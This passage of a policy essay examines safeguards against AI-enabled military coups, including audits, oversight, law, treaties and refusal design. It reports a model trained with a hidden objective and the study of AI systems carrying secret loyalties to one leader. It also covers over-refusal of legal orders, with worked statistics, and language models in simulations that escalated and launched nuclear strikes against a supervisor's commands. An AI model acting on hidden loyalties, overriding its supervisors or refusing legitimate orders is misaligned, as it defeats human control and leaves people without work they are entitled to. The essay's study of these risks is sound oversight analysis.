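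Independent audits could catch a hidden loyalty in an AI system before an army buys the system. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the one that could only ask it questions failed. *AI-enabled coups* proposes also giving auditors the training code and a history of every change to it. Companies dislike sharing such secrets, and each extra copy gives spies another chance to steal them.

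The report also proposes taking a digital fingerprint of each finished model and storing it in several safe places. Anyone could then check whether someone had altered the model, although the fingerprint cannot show that the original was trustworthy. Even a perfect audit would not help against a president who openly ordered robots to obey him, because there would be no secret to find.

That makes legislators particularly important. In a Brennan Center report, *The Business of Military AI*, Ayoub (2026) warns that the Pentagon is spending tens of billions of dollars on new technology "at breakneck speed" and that, without oversight, military AI could endanger lives and civil liberties. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, so that a president cannot keep one indefinitely without its approval. But soldiers need to be paid every month, whereas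 a robot Congress has already bought will keep working after the funding stops, at least until it breaks. Congress would therefore have more power over armed robots before it buys them than after.

*AI-enabled coups* recommends telling legislators from all the major parties what military AI can do and whose orders it follows. The information might leak, and many legislators would need expert help to understand it. A president could cite secrecy rules to withhold it, and a legislative majority loyal to the president might not ask for it.

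Wider access to capable AI mainly protects against a few people having it to themselves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) favours AI that more people can use and help shape over AI that a few control. But wide access to a model that designs weapons would also help terrorists. *AI-enabled coups* proposes sharing political and strategic abilities widely, giving hacking tools first to people who protect important systems, and limiting weapons design to several government bodies that watch each other. If legislators could ask an equally capable AI about a president's plans, they would at least notice a trick sooner.

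| Safeguard | Route to power it blocks | Main cost | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided command | A leader giving orders to the whole force directly | Slower decisions and more officers | The president or defence secretary, unless a statute protects it |
| Several suppliers | One company's hidden loyalty | Complexity and possibly weaker AI | The defence secretary |
| Independent audits | Hidden loyalty from any company | Exposure of trade secrets | The company, unless the law requires audits |
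| Legislative oversight | Open loyalty to one leader, and secret weapons programmes | Delay and leaks | A loyal majority, or a president who withholds information |
| Wider access | Exclusive use of the best AI | Misuse by criminals and enemies | The company, or officials who restrict the model |

The president or his appointees could weaken every one of these safeguards. *AI-enabled coups* accepts that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. But it argues that removing them takes effort and attracts attention, and that some leaders would think of a coup only if they saw an easy opportunity. This argument is plausible for an opportunist, but less so for someone who has planned a coup from the start.

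### What American law requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, would do little to stop the order in the example. The 2023 version requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require that a person approve each attack, or that more than one person approve a deployment. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons, but the deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The department can also rewrite the directive, because it is a policy and not a statute.

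The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 is stronger. It makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. But Congress gives broad permission in the Insurrection Act.

Robots may open another gap in the law. Congress lets the Pentagon lend equipment to the police but restricts how far a "member" of the armed forces may directly take part in searches and arrests. A robot looks more like equipment than a member, so the restriction might not cover it. A court might decide that Congress would never have wanted police to borrow a robot battalion, but it would be safer for Congress to close the gap before anyone tries to use it.

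Senator Richard Blumenthal's Insurrection Act of 2025 would define emergencies more narrowly, require Congress to approve longer deployments and let courts review them. The bill is about troops, so lawmakers would still need to add rules for machines. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Congress has already declared, in its defence act for 2025, that AI should not weaken the principle that launching nuclear weapons requires positive human action. A similar declaration about using robots against Americans would be a modest start, though easier to ignore than a ban.

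Without such laws, many of the limits on the government's use of AI have come from contracts. *AI-enabled coups* considers contracts promising because a company and an agency can agree on terms without waiting for Congress. But the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed that they are weak when the government can punish one supplier and turn to another. The public may never see the terms, and citizens whom the government harms usually cannot sue to enforce them. A statute would bind every supplier and every official, so no company would lose business by insisting on its limits.

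### Treaty talks

In Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), the agreement followed 13 years of discussion and gives experts two years to write the text. The governments did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

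Even a binding text might not protect protesters. The talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons that covers armed conflict but expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Unless the drafters choose a wider scope, a government could ignore the new rules when using force against protesters at home.

Inspectors would also struggle to check compliance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how a Cold War treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No equivalent measurement exists for an AI. Two identical robots could run different software, one designed to obey the law and the other to obey a single person, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight.

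Governments can still make limited promises about things people can count or watch, such as how many officers must take part in a launch exercise. Fujimoto and Benz discuss confidence-building measures of this kind, in which rivals share information without accepting fixed limits. These measures might reduce the fear that drives armies to automate too quickly. That would also help protect safeguards at home, because competition with a rival is the main excuse for skipping them.

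### What commanders could object to

Officers have good reasons to dislike machines that need approval before they act. A warship's crew may have less than a minute to stop a missile, which is too little time to get approval from three people. Sending robots into a city, however, is much slower, and an extra hour will rarely decide the outcome. The strictest rules could therefore apply to force used at home, with looser ones for missile defence. But the same drones can often do both jobs, so the rules would have to depend on where the drones are and whom they are attacking. The rules would also have to cover cases where plotters have captured the people who must approve.

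An AI designed to refuse illegal orders could also refuse too many legal ones. Suppose an army gives its machines 100,000 orders, of which 100 are illegal. An AI that refused 95 percent of the illegal orders and 1 percent of the legal ones would refuse 95 illegal orders and 999 legal ones. Commanders would soon learn to treat refusals as faults and would ask for a way to overrule them. Sending the roughly 1,100 refused orders to human lawyers would help, if they could answer in time.

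An enemy could exploit the same caution by disguising fighters as protesters or forging a court order. But machines designed simply to obey can be unreliable too. Fujimoto and Benz cite an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises, and all of them tended to escalate. In later tests of 12 newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. All these models are now old, but an army can hardly assume that a machine will do exactly what it is told just because it isn't designed to refuse illegal orders.

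The objection about democracy is harder to answer while companies write the rules. Voters did not choose Anthropic's definition of illegitimate power, and an elected president can reasonably ask why it should bind the army. O'Keefe and colleagues answer this well by arguing that aligning AI with the law is more legitimate than aligning it with a company's values. If Congress decided which orders a machine must refuse, a machine that refused one would be carrying out the decision of elected lawmakers, much as a soldier who refuses an illegal order does now.

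A president would probably resist such a law, but politicians do not know who will win the next few elections. *AI-enabled coups* argues that even powerful leaders should want strong protections if they do not know who will end up in control. Even if a party expects to command the robots at first, its rivals may command them four years later, so its legislators have a selfish reason to agree on limits before either party has a robot army.
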